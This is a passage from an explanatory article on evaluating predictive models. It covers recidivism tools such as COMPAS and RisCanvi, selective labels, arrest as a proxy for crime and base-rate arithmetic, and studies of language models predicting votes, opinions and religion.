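z = −1 − age/100 + (previous arrests)/2 + ρ × (heavily policed area)

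into the logistic function. For a 30-year-old with two previous arrests, this gives a 43% chance of offending outside the heavily policed areas. Inside them, the chance is 31% if ρ is −0.5 and 55% if ρ is 0.5. The model without the area was better at ranking the simulated offenders above the others when ρ was negative, and the model with the area was better when ρ was sufficiently positive.

Nobody knows the value of ρ, so the exercise can't show whether courts should use neighbourhood. But it weakens the claim that forecasters don't need theory, which partly supports Sublime's complaint about "theory-free" models. Someone who wants to predict crime from arrest data needs a view of how arrests come about, even if they never claim that any feature causes crime.

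Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also tried the idea on a synthetic version of real health records, which included both costs and a better measure of need. They trained two models to predict costs, one with 150 features and one with 128 that left out past costs and demographic facts. They then checked which patients had at least three chronic diseases the following year. The smaller model found more of these patients at every programme size, and enrolled more black patients.

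### Outcomes that nobody could observe

Even a perfect record of crimes would leave out what some defendants would have done. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, and it arises in four steps:

1. A judge decides whom to release, using the file and impressions from the courtroom.
2. Officials can record whether each released person has a new arrest.
3. A jailed person has no chance to reoffend outside, so nobody learns what would have happened after release.
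4. A modeller trains on the released people, and courts then use the model for everyone.

The Kent County data behind one of the COMPAS scales cover only released defendants. Similarly, Kim and Zilinsky's accuracy figure applies only to people who voted for one of the two big parties and agreed to an interview.

Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. The judge releases 40, mostly those whose families came to court and promised to keep an eye on them, and jails the other 60. The police later arrest eight of the 40, or 20%. If half of the 60 would also have been arrested after release, the true rate for all 100 is 38%. A model trained on the 40 gives everyone a risk of 20%, so a court that relied on it to release all 100 would see almost twice as many arrests as it expected.

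The error arises only if the judge noticed something useful that is missing from the file. If the judge's impressions were worthless, jailed and released people with the same file would behave alike, and 20% would be about right. The usual statistical corrections assume that such people do behave alike. According to an appendix to *It's COMPASlicated*, this assumption often fails in criminal justice, because judges consider case details and signs of community ties that the records lack. Also, if judges never release a certain kind of defendant, the data contain no comparable person from whom to estimate the risk.

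Comparing lenient with strict judges can help estimate how often some jailed defendants would have been rearrested if released. Suppose a court assigns cases at random, so that two judges each see 1,000 similar defendants. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 105 (15%) are rearrested. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 180 (20%) are rearrested. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would have released, the additional 200 people account for 75 of the rearrests, which gives an estimated rate of 37.5% for defendants whom only the strict judge would jail. This method fails if the judges disagree about who is dangerous rather than about how much danger to accept, and it provides no estimate for the 100 people whom both would jail.

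The modeller can calculate bounds by assuming first that none of those 100 would have had a new arrest, then that all of them would. The rate for all 1,000 defendants therefore lies between 18% and 28%. The strict judge's data alone would give a much wider range, from 10.5% to 40.5%. If the people whom even the lenient judge jails are at least as risky as the additional 200, the lower bound rises to about 22%. The modeller can also use sensitivity analysis, which means varying how much the judge's unrecorded information might matter and reporting how far the results move. Bounds can be too wide to settle a dispute, but a single number would hide how much the answer depends on assumptions.

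### Faults in the Broward County data

One of the four problems that Bao and colleagues list with ProPublica's data set is the cutoff error that Barenstein found, which kept too many people with a new arrest in the two-year file. The error distorts precision, the share of flagged people who have the outcome. But Barenstein found that it had little effect on overall accuracy and none on the false positive rate, the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags. That rate depends only on people without a new arrest, and ProPublica had selected those correctly. Barenstein also noticed an unexplained drop in assessments in June and July 2013, which was already present in the county's data.

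The two-year follow-up is also a problem, because the county used the scores mainly for decisions before trial and the window includes arrests after a case had closed. Bao and colleagues argue that such an arrest calls for a new assessment and shouldn't count for or against the old one. But Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, describe COMPAS as predicting rearrest within two years or failure to appear in court. The window therefore suits a test of COMPAS's general forecast better than a test of its value to a judge deciding on release before trial.

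Third, Bao and colleagues object that researchers choose an arbitrary threshold and treat everyone who scores above it as a predicted reoffender. Even a top score may indicate a fairly modest risk. In a Kentucky test of a different tool, the Public Safety Assessment, only 26% of the people with the highest scores were arrested again.

The last item on the list is a consequence of selective labels. If people with high scores were more likely to be in jail, and ProPublica left out people in jail, the data contain too few high scorers. The remaining people have more similar scores and are harder to tell apart, so COMPAS could look less accurate than it would if the county had released everyone. The size of this effect is difficult to work out from ProPublica's account.

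Bao and colleagues add that the race categories treat Hispanic as a race rather than an ethnicity and omit Pacific Islanders, which matters when researchers compare groups. They advise against using the data as a general test bed for new algorithms. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the field's data, says the collection drew attention to fairness but warns that results on biased data may differ a good deal from a model's true accuracy and fairness. The data are still useful for studying what COMPAS did in Broward County if researchers correct the cutoff and describe the outcome as rearrest rather than crime.

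### Is violent rearrest a better label?

Defenders of risk scores accept that arrests for drugs and traffic offences depend heavily on where the police look, but argue that arrests for violence are much less distorted. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) sets out three arguments for this view. The racial make-up of violent offenders in victims' reports roughly matches that of people arrested for violence. Several studies found that the police arrest black violent offenders at lower rates than white ones, the opposite of what many critics would expect. And officers have less discretion over whether to arrest someone for a violent crime.

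To test the argument, Fogliato and colleagues examined about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each had one victim and one offender, both listed as black or white. The table gives the percentage of incidents that led to an arrest.

| Offence | White offender | Black offender |
|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
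| Forcible rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| All of these | 56% | 42% |

These figures support the defenders on one point. They give no sign that arrests for violence exaggerate the share of crimes that black people commit, and for robbery and assault they suggest that arrests understate it.

But the chance of arrest still varies greatly, and much of the racial gap reflects where people live. In both Memphis and Nashville, police arrested black and white offenders at similar rates. Memphis had the lower arrest rate, and it accounted for 51% of Tennessee's recorded simple assaults by black offenders but 5% of those by white offenders. This produced most of the state's 20-point racial gap. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with black victims, or that residents who distrust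 the police may cooperate less. Their data can't separate these explanations. When they controlled for the circumstances of each crime, the estimated link between race and arrest changed in size and even direction depending on which incidents they examined.

Arrest rates also vary by type of crime. About a quarter of recorded rapes led to an arrest, compared with more than half of aggravated assaults. A model trained on violent rearrest may therefore underrate someone likely to commit rape compared with someone equally likely to commit assault. The police records also leave out crimes the police don't know about, and victims reported only about two in five violent crimes in 2019. Murder has the highest arrest rate and a fairly small racial gap, but it made up only 0.3% of the incidents, too few to train most models.

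Violent rearrest is therefore a better label than any rearrest if the main worry is that police stop black people more often for minor offences. It is still a poor basis for comparing people from places with very different arrest rates. A model trained and used only within Memphis would avoid comparisons with Nashville, though it might not have enough data. Surveys that ask people about their own offending are another check, but Fogliato and colleagues note that most cover young people in a few areas.

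### Questions to ask about a label

A reviewer can put the following questions to the makers of any of these models:

1. What exact event produces the label, over what period, and who records it? "Reoffending" is too vague an answer if the data contain arrests.
2. Who chose this outcome, and why? The recommendations for health data in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* ask for documentation of who decided on the labels and how they generated them, with a warning wherever proxies or personal discretion played a part.
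3. Among people who really have the trait or commit the act, does the chance of a record vary with place, race, income or any feature in the model? Mhasawade, D’Amour and Pfohl (2024) propose criteria for detecting such bias from a diagram of what causes what.
4. Can anyone compare the label with a better measure, even for a small sample? Victim surveys, confidential interviews or a second survey question may be enough to reveal a large error.
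5. Who has no label, and whose decision caused that? A table that enters jailed people as "no rearrest" treats detention as good behaviour.
6. Did people with and without the outcome enter the data under the same rules, and did the researchers follow them for the same length of time?
7. How much would the results change under other plausible assumptions about unrecorded outcomes? If halving the arrest rate in one district reverses the ranking of two groups, users should know that.
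8. For which decision is the label good enough? A public defender's office planning next year's caseload needs a forecast of arrests, and for that purpose rearrest is exactly the right label.

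## Testing predictions of politics and religion

Once a reviewer knows what the label records, they can check how well the model predicts it. An accuracy figure means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of guessing the most common answer for everyone. Li and Yao (2026), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1*, gave OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 a list of 33 background facts about each of 100 Americans and asked it to guess their opinions. It was right 89% of the time about whether they thought the benefits of childhood vaccines outweigh the risks. But about 90% of the people in the survey thought so, so guessing "yes" for everyone would have done about as well without any background facts.

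A fair test therefore takes three steps:

1. Hold some people out of the training data, and measure accuracy only on them.
2. Work out how often the commonest answer would be right for the same people.
3. Add features in stages, for example a few background facts, then a longer list, then opinions the people have stated themselves, and record the gain at each stage.

The last step shows where the accuracy comes from. A seller may truthfully say that a model predicts most votes correctly, even when nearly all of its accuracy comes from knowing which party each person supports.

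Language models make the first step harder because they are trained on much of the public internet, which may include the answers to the test. Li and Yao also tested GPT-4.1 on votes, and chose the November 2024 election because the model's training data ends in June of that year.

### Five facts about American voters

Kim and Zilinsky's study of the American National Election Studies includes all three steps. They trained separate models on each survey wave from 1952 to 2020. They first used the five facts, then added religion, church attendance, region, type of area, work, home ownership and marital status. The table gives the average percentage of held-out respondents whom the models classified correctly.

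| Features | Method | Vote | Party identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, race, education, income | Random forest | 63.9% | 63.4% |
| The same five | Logistic regression | 64.5% | 63.9% |
| Longer list | Random forest | 67.4% | 67.2% |
| Longer list | Logistic regression | 66.8% | 67.0% |

Always guessing the most common answer is a slightly harder standard to beat than a coin toss. In the official results of these elections, the more popular of the two big parties won about 54% of the two-party vote on average. Someone who always guessed that party would have been wrong about 46% of the time. The five-fact models are wrong about 36% of the time, so they make roughly a fifth fewer mistakes. In a landslide such as 1972, when Richard Nixon won about 62% of the two-party vote, guessing "Republican" for everyone would have been almost as accurate as the models are on average.

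The choice of method made almost no difference. Random forests can pick up combinations of facts that a simple sum misses, such as an effect of education that differs between men and women. They did no better on the five facts, so the facts probably contain too little information for more accurate predictions.

Kim and Zilinsky also found no statistically significant trend in accuracy for votes or party identity, with either method or either list. This counts against the idea that American social groups have sorted themselves into political camps. Opposing changes may have cancelled each other out. Education has become a stronger predictor of the vote in recent elections, while racial groups seem to have moved closer together politically between 2012 and 2020.

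They then added each respondent's party identification, on a seven-point scale, to the models. This made votes much easier to predict, increasingly so over the decades. Adding other attitudes as well helped little. American votes have thus become more predictable from people's stated party loyalties, but not from their age, race or income.

### Why large gaps between groups give weak predictions

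Any of these models will find that a white man who left education after high school is more likely to vote Republican than a woman of colour with a degree. Even so, the best of them misclassified 34% of voters in 2020. To see how both can be true, suppose a model knows only which group each voter belongs to. The best it can do is to guess the majority choice of each group, which gives

best possible accuracy = Σ (share of voters in group g) × max(p_g, 1 − p_g)

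where p_g is the share of group g that votes Democratic.

Suppose a tenth of voters belong to a minority that votes 85% Democratic, and the other nine tenths vote 45% Democratic, a gap of 40 points. The best rule, guessing "Democrat" for the minority and "Republican" for everyone else, is right for 0.1 × 85% + 0.9 × 55% = 58% of voters. Guessing "Republican" for everybody would be right for 51%. Despite the 40-point gap, knowing which group voters belong to improves accuracy by only seven points, because the group that is easy to predict is small and the large group is almost evenly split.

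The formula also gives the maximum accuracy for any model. If group membership is the only feature in this example, no algorithm can exceed 58%, however much data it has. More features help only if they divide voters into groups that are more united. This limit applies to the most advanced language models as much as to logistic regression, because neither can extract information from a person's age and income that isn't there.

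### From the group to the person

The ecological fallacy is drawing a conclusion about a person from a group average. In its simplest form, someone assumes that every member of a group makes the same choice as the majority. Going by the Dutch survey, a teacher who assumed that every student with a Moroccan background was fasting daily would be wrong about nearly one in five. A teacher who knows nothing else about a student from this group can say that the student has an 82% chance of fasting daily without committing the fallacy.

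A subtler version arises when researchers have figures for places but not for people. Here are two invented districts with 100 voters each.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates voting Democratic | 4 of 20 (20%) | 36 of 60 (60%) |
| Non-graduates voting Democratic | 28 of 80 (35%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| Everyone voting Democratic | 32 of 100 | 66 of 100 |

In both districts, graduates are less likely to vote Democratic than their neighbours. The South has more graduates and more Democratic voters, but some other difference between the districts accounts for its larger Democratic vote. Someone who saw only the bottom row and the number of graduates would wrongly conclude that graduates lean Democratic. A model built on district totals would overestimate graduates' chance of voting Democratic relative to their neighbours in each district.

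Modellers who can't get individual records often use postcode averages instead. These averages are safe enough as features, provided the label comes from individuals. The Dutch model of fasting meets this condition, so its weights reflect how well a neighbourhood predicts individual answers.

### Giving a profile to a language model

A researcher can also describe a person in words and ask a language model how that person would vote, without supplying a table of training data. Li and Yao did this for 2,882 voters from the 2024 American National Election Studies, using ten facts such as sex, race, education, household income, sexual orientation and number of children. In this group, 53% had voted for Kamala Harris. Despite its training on text about American politics, GPT-4.1 predicted only 61.0% of the votes correctly, compared with 64.8% for a logistic regression on the same facts. Li and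 Yao don't report testing the regression on held-out people, so its accuracy may be slightly overstated. Still, both results are close to Kim and Zilinsky's.

In another experiment, GPT-4.1 voted on behalf of imaginary people, 1,000 in each of nine states, given only their race, age, sex and state. The majority chose the actual winner in eight states. But in California, 98.2% of the imaginary voters chose Harris and none chose Donald Trump, whereas the real shares were 58.7% and 38.5%. Every imaginary black voter in the nine states supported Harris, compared with 83% of real black voters. GPT-4.1 committed the ecological fallacy by applying a correct generalisation, that California is a Democratic state, to nearly every individual Californian.

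Adding facts about income, marriage and schooling made the predictions worse. The model predicted the right winner in only five of the nine states, and more Democratic votes in all nine. Another language model had made up these extra facts, so they may have added their own bias.

*What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2025) compares people's backgrounds with their earlier opinions as predictors of their later ones, using data on 5,775 users of the debate website Debate.org. The researchers sorted each user's statements by date and asked nine language models to predict the latest fifth. A typical task was to predict whether a user would agree that euthanasia should be legal. The researchers gave the models either no information about the user, a background profile, the user's earlier opinions, or both the profile and the opinions. They removed earlier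 opinions that were nearly the same as the one to be predicted, so that the models would not be given the answer.

They scored the models by macro F1, which is stricter than accuracy when one answer is more common. For each possible answer, it combines precision with recall, the share of people who really gave that answer whom the model correctly assigned to it:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

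Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each possible answer. Suppose 80 of 100 users agree with a statement. A model that always predicts "agree" has an accuracy of 80%. Its F1 is 89% for "agree" but zero for "disagree", because it never predicts "disagree". Its macro F1 is therefore only 44%. Guessing at random between two equally common answers gives a macro F1 of about 50%.

| What the model saw | Mean macro F1 of nine models |
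|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 50.5% |
| Background profile | 56.0% |
| Earlier opinions | 56.5% |
| Both | 57.8% |

The gains are small, and the two kinds of information overlap. The best model, Microsoft's Phi-4, reached 63.5% with both kinds of information. All nine models Malone and colleagues tested were small even for the time, with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), so larger current models may do better.

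Religious opinions were the easiest to predict. For politics and religion, the background profile helped about as much as earlier opinions did, while for cars and travel the earlier opinions were much more useful. Malone and colleagues take this as a sign that political and religious beliefs depend more on social identity. There is a simpler explanation, though. In the example they print, the "background" of a 23-year-old man includes not only his schooling and income but also the facts that he is a libertarian and an agnostic. The model then has to guess whether he thinks that God is needed to explain the universe. A profile like this already contains much of the answer, so the 56.0% can't show how far social background alone would go. (The model predicted that he would disagree, and along the way promoted him from agnostic to atheist.)

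### What a person's own words add

People reveal more when they write. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) also used Debate.org, where 3,511 debaters had identified themselves as Republicans or Democrats, and added about 2,000 Reddit users. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, one text at a time and asked it to name the writer's party and rate its confidence from 1 to 5. The most successful way to classify a person was to take a majority vote among only the texts about which the model was most confident.

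The table shows GPT-4o's macro F1. The two parties were about equally common, so a random guess would score 50%. "Non-political" means the text came from a debate or forum on another subject, such as science or music.

| | One non-political text | A person's non-political texts | A person's political texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate.org | 61.9% | 68.5% | 75.0% |
| Reddit | 60.6% | 79.9% | 82.9% |

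A single text about a non-political subject is therefore no more revealing than five demographic facts, but a collection of such texts can be. On Debate.org, posts about religion predicted the writer's party almost as well as posts about politics, with a score of 74.2%. Posts about sports, fashion and films predicted it less well. The model was more confident when a text contained openly political words such as "abortion", or names that have acquired political associations, such as Tesla and Taylor Swift. The results held up when Lee and colleagues used a stricter filter to remove hidden political content.

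The Reddit figures overstate how well the models would do in real life. Reddit users don't state their party, so Lee and colleagues picked people whose comments were popular in a forum for conservatives or one for Democrats. These people are committed partisans, whose politics are easier to predict than those of lukewarm or undecided people. The debaters at least chose their own labels, but people who join a debating website aren't typical voters either.

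Words predict people's politics better than background does because they are particular to each person, and because politics partly determines what people write about and which words they choose. Millions of people share the same age, race, income and schooling but vote differently. Background comes earlier and, if it affects the vote, does so through a long chain of experiences that turns out differently for different people.

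Predictions from text also improve with more texts per person. If a model is right about 62% of single texts and its mistakes are independent, a majority vote over seven texts will be right about 75% of the time. The real mistakes aren't independent, because a Democrat who sounds like a Republican in one post probably does so in the next, so the actual gain on Debate.org, with about six texts per person, was smaller. Reddit users had about 23 texts each, which may explain part of their higher score. Predictions from five demographic facts can't improve this way, because collecting the same facts again adds no information.

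*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) cites an experiment in which researchers used transcripts of longer interviews to build AI personas, or digital twins, of over 1,000 people. The twins were built to answer as the real people would, and they reached a "relative accuracy" of 85% on questions from the General Social Survey. This figure is the twin's accuracy divided by the person's own consistency when answering the same questions twice. If people repeat 80% of their answers, for example, a relative accuracy of 85% means the twins got 68% of the answers right.

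These results concern predictions from people's posts, so they do not support models that use only social background, such as postcode and income. They do raise a greater privacy concern, because anyone with access to a language model can now try to make such predictions from a stranger's posts without collecting training data.

### Good totals without good individual guesses

A model can describe an electorate well even if it is bad at guessing individual votes. In *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the 2021 Czech parliamentary election from a representative survey of 3,880 adults. They turned ten facts about each respondent into a short description in Czech, for example of a 43-year-old man in full-time work in a village near Beroun. Eight were about background, and the other two were the respondent's interest in politics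 and opinion of their own living standard. Four OpenAI models then estimated the chance that each respondent had voted and the chance that they had chosen each party.

The researchers didn't force a single guess. They added up the probabilities:

party's share = Σᵢ P(i voted) × P(i chose the party) / Σᵢ P(i voted)

Someone with an 80% chance of voting, and a 50% chance of choosing a particular party if they vote, contributes 0.4 of a vote to that party. When these fractions were added up, the average gap between each party's predicted share and its official share was small.

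Neruda and colleagues say that the models' predictions for individuals are noisy and biased, and they tested whether the errors would cancel out in the total. An accurate total wouldn't show that the models can predict individuals. If two parties each win half the vote, a program that gives everyone a 50% chance of supporting either party will reproduce the result perfectly, although it can't tell voters apart.

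The models' training data also included text written well after the election, so their predictions may have reflected the known result. The researchers checked for this by asking the models for the outcome directly, and by asking how an unspecified resident of the country had voted. Any test on a past election needs such checks. The smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, also made a stranger error, giving 61% of the respondents no chance of having voted.

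Predicting individuals more accurately can make the predicted total less accurate. If 70% of a group agree with a statement, guessing "agree" for every member is right 70% of the time but makes the group look unanimous. Assigning "agree" to a random 70% and "disagree" to the rest reproduces the group's split but is right only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) found that some changes to the instructions made language models agree more often with individual respondents but made the overall spread of answers less realistic.

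The distinction matters commercially because some companies now ask AI what the public thinks instead of asking people, a practice called "silicon sampling". The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, tested it by comparing answers from digital twins with its own opinion polls. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), Smith reports that the twins estimated public opinion poorly and were especially inaccurate for Republicans and black adults. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), Smith reports that they also tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and to make some answers nearly universal. Both faults resemble the Californians' unanimity in Li and Yao's experiment.

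*Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by the survey company Verasight, found the opposite distortion in a twin system called THESEUS, which pulled every group towards an even split. As a result, its average error was larger for Democrats (13.8 percentage points), Republicans (11.7) and independents (10.4) than for the whole public (6.6). It came within about two points on Trump's approval rating, which pollsters ask about constantly, but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or more obscure questions. Raising the number of twins from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, because a larger sample removes random error but not a mistake that all the twins share. Verasight has an interest in the outcome, since its business is surveying real people.

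*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada, and its results suggest that neither pattern holds everywhere. The models exaggerated the differences between groups on some topics and understated them on others, and they rarely identified which groups differed most. Different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question. Errors were larger for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

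Ratto also compared the models with a simple alternative that gives every group the survey's overall average. Even though the models were given each group's sex, age or income, their answers were less accurate than this average. This is a serious failure, and obsolete models don't explain it, because Ratto published the result in December 2026. But the result applies to models that have to estimate answers from general knowledge. A model trained on real answers from the same survey can learn how large the differences between groups are.

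In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, every model again made larger errors for Republicans than for Democrats. On a question about vaccines, party was the only characteristic linked to larger errors in all the models after the researchers controlled for the others. A company that uses twins to estimate national opinion could therefore be misled mostly about Republicans.

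### Religion from names

Religion is sometimes much easier to predict than politics, because a single fact, such as a person's name, can reveal it. Earlier methods looked names up in a dictionary and couldn't classify any that weren't listed. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's classifiers use letter patterns, so they also work on unfamiliar names. Adding the name of a parent or spouse improved accuracy further, since it may clarify a name that is ambiguous by itself.

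A model that always answers "Hindu" is right for 84% of the Indian households, but its macro F1 is only 46% when the task is to separate Hindus from everyone else, because it never identifies anyone from a minority. Reviewers should therefore ask for separate results for each religion, especially the small ones, where a few members of the majority wrongly assigned to a religion can outnumber its correctly identified members.

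Because parents usually choose from the names their community uses, a name reflects the family's tradition at the time of birth. It can't show whether the person prays, has converted or has stopped believing. A model that uses only names will make the same prediction for two brothers called Muhammad and Ahmed, even if one is devout and the other is an atheist. The model can still be highly accurate if the label is the religion that a household reports to a survey, since that also depends mostly on community.

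Around 2018, researchers looked for signs of religion in Facebook status updates rather than in names. A status update may mention prayer or a church, and it can change when the writer's beliefs do. But many believers never write about religion, whereas almost everyone has a name. Status updates are therefore better evidence of what a person is thinking about, while names are more useful for sorting a whole population by community. A reviewer should also ask who consented to either use of data and what legal authority it has.

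A model that predicts religion from names may fail outside the region its training data came from. In South Asia, Arabic names suggest a Muslim family, but many Arab Christians also have Arabic names, and many Indonesian Muslims have names of Sanskrit origin. Megawati Sukarnoputri, a former president of Indonesia, is Muslim, but a model trained on Indian households would probably classify her as Hindu.

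## Testing predictions of reoffending

RisCanvi is a risk assessment tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. Its scores inform staff evaluations, which judges consider when deciding on parole. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, tested it on 1,881 people who left prison in 2019, and its predictions were correct for 71.5% of them. Guessing that nobody would return would have been correct for 71%, because only 29% returned to prison for a new crime within five years. RisCanvi did about as well as this guess because it seldom predicted a return, and it missed 84.3% of the people who did go back.

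Accuracy counts false positives and false negatives together, so it doesn't show how many of each a model makes. A false positive may keep someone in prison who would not have reoffended, while a false negative may mean a new victim. Reviewers should therefore ask for measures that separate the two.

| Measure | Definition | RisCanvi |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all predictions that were right | 71.5% |
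| Recall | Share of reoffenders whom the model flagged | 15.7% |
| False positive rate | Share of non-reoffenders whom the model flagged | 5.2% |
| Precision | Share of flagged people who reoffended | about 56% |

The precision figure follows from the recall and F1 score that Singh and Castillo report.

All four measures depend on the threshold. A lower threshold would make RisCanvi flag more people, which would raise its recall and its false positive rate. To judge the scores themselves, researchers usually report the AUC, the chance that a random person who reoffended has a higher score than a random person who didn't. Suppose two reoffenders have scores of 8 and 4, and three other people have scores of 6, 3 and 2. If each reoffender is paired with each of the others, the reoffender has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A tie counts as half, and guessing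 gives an AUC of 0.5.

According to Gizmodo, the company behind COMPAS said that its tool matches an "increasingly accepted AUC standard of 0.70". At that level, when someone who reoffended is paired with someone who didn't, the tool ranks the two in the wrong order three times in ten. Sublime complains that the AUC makes it hard to see a model's precision. His complaint is reasonable, because the AUC covers every possible threshold, and a judge can't use it to work out how many false positives to expect at the one the court uses.

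A model should also be calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the people it gives a 30% risk should reoffend. Halving every probability a model produced would leave its AUC unchanged, because the order of the people would stay the same, but a judge who relied on the halved probabilities would badly underestimate the danger. A model that gave every Catalan prisoner a 29% risk would be well calibrated for the 2019 group but couldn't distinguish those more likely to reoffend from the rest. A reviewer needs both the AUC and a check of calibration, ideally in the place where officials will use the tool, because a model trained where half the people are rearrested will tend to exaggerate the risk where only a fifth are.

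### The arithmetic of rare outcomes

Sublime also warns against relying on accuracy, using a hypothetical example in which cities use AI and CCTV to pick out criminals. For London, he assumes a population of 9.6 million, of whom 1–2% are criminals. At 1%, there are 96,000 offenders and 9,504,000 other people. If precision and recall are both 90%, the system flags 86,400 offenders, who make up 90% of everyone it flags, and 9,600 false positives.

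This number is small only because Sublime assumed a high precision. To achieve it, the system could flag no more than 9,600 of the 9.5 million innocent people, which means clearing 99.9% of them. Someone who hears that a test is "90% accurate" is more likely to imagine that it catches 90% of offenders and clears 90% of everyone else. The results of such a test would be much worse:

| | Offenders | Others | Total |
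|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 86,400 | 950,400 | 1,036,800 |
| Cleared | 9,600 | 8,553,600 | 8,563,200 |
| Total | 96,000 | 9,504,000 | 9,600,000 |

It would flag 950,400 innocent people, 99 times as many as in Sublime's calculation, and only about 8% of the people it flagged would be offenders. With r as the base rate, the general formula is

precision = (recall × r) / (recall × r + false positive rate × (1 − r))

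When r is tiny, even a low false positive rate produces far more false alarms than there are offenders to find.

Sublime's table contains a second mistake. It also gives 960,000 misclassified Londoners at 90% accuracy, on the assumption that accuracy, precision and recall are all 90%. They can't be. With 90% precision and recall, the system makes 9,600 false positives and misses 9,600 offenders. That is 19,200 errors among 9.6 million people, an accuracy of 99.8%. If precision and recall both equal v, then

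accuracy = 1 − 2r(1 − v)

Unless the system is perfect, this equals v only when r is one half, so all three figures could be 90% only in a city where half the people were criminals.

The figure of 960,000 is therefore far too high for a system with 90% precision and recall. But by assuming such high precision, Sublime understates the risk of false positives. He calculates that a system with 95% precision and recall would wrongly convict 4,800 to 9,600 Londoners. A system that caught 95% of offenders and cleared 95% of other people would flag about 475,000 innocent people, though hopefully courts would require further evidence before convicting them.

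The London example is less relevant to reoffending, because reoffending is far more common among people leaving jail or prison than crime is among the general public. The next table gives the precision of two imaginary tests at different base rates. The first correctly flags 90% of the people with the outcome and correctly clears 90% of the others. For the second, both rates are 65%, which is closer to what real risk tools achieve.

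| Outcome | Base rate | Precision of 90% test | Precision of 65% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being a criminal (Sublime's London) | 1% | 8% | 2% |
| New violent arrest (Broward County sample) | 11% | 53% | 19% |
| Return to prison (Catalonia) | 29% | 79% | 43% |
| Any new arrest (Broward County sample) | 48% | 89% | 63% |

Tests of equal quality can be right about most of the people they flag for any rearrest but wrong about four in five of those they flag for violence. Violence, the outcome courts fear most, is rarer than rearrest in general, so predicting it produces more false alarms for every correct prediction.

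### Online workers against COMPAS

Defenders of risk scores often say that judges' intuition is worse. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, compared COMPAS with 400 people who presumably knew little about criminal justice. They took 1,000 defendants from the Broward County data, 48% of whom were arrested again within two years. Through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, they paid each person to read short descriptions of 50 defendants and predict who would reoffend. The descriptions gave only sex, age, the current charge and its seriousness, and earlier adult and juvenile offences.

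The workers were right 62% of the time on average. Twenty workers assessed each defendant, and when Dressel and Farid pooled the 20 answers, accuracy rose to 67%. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) gives 65.2% for COMPAS and calls the difference from the pooled answers statistically insignificant. Predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right for 52% of defendants.

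Dressel and Farid also trained simple models. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*, a logistic regression on the seven facts was right 66.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% for COMPAS. A model with just two features, age and number of previous convictions, performed almost the same as COMPAS. In Popular Science's *Courts use algorithms to help determine sentencing*, Farid said that accuracy hadn't risen as they added more complex data, and that there might be no further signal to find.

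If age and criminal record can predict reoffending as well as COMPAS, most of COMPAS's predictive power needn't come from facts about someone's family, schooling or friends. Developers who include a question about whether a defendant's parents went to prison should have to show that the answer improves predictions. Previous convictions depend partly on where the police patrol, but they at least record something the defendant was found to have done.

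COMPAS's maker objected that Dressel and Farid had no independent sample to validate their findings. In *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, the risk assessment specialists Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues argued that the contest itself was flawed. The workers saw only facts known to predict crime, whereas a judge has to find these in a long file. The workers also learned after each guess whether they were right, and received a $5 bonus if they got more than 65% right. Holsinger and colleagues suspected that some had looked up the best predictors of reoffending on the internet, and included a screenshot of a Google search to show how easy this was. They added that COMPAS had beaten the individual workers by a statistically significant margin. It had tied only with groups of 20, and courts rarely have 20 judges available to decide a case.

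In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), Lin, Jung and colleagues tested these objections with 645 new participants. They asked for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, and told only some participants how each case had turned out. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for the same 1,000 Broward County defendants, with any probability above 50% counted as a "yes".

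| Outcome | People without feedback | People with feedback | COMPAS | New logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any new arrest (48%) | 62% | 64% | 65% | 68% |
| New violent arrest (11%) | 60% | 83% | 89% | 89% |

The top row confirms Dressel and Farid's result. In the bottom row, the algorithms scored well above the participants, but their 89% is no better than the score for predicting that nobody will be violent. The participants scored lower because they overestimated the risk, even though Lin and colleagues had repeatedly told them the base rate. Those who received feedback gradually learned to predict fewer arrests. Judges seldom get such feedback, and may never learn what happened to the people they released.

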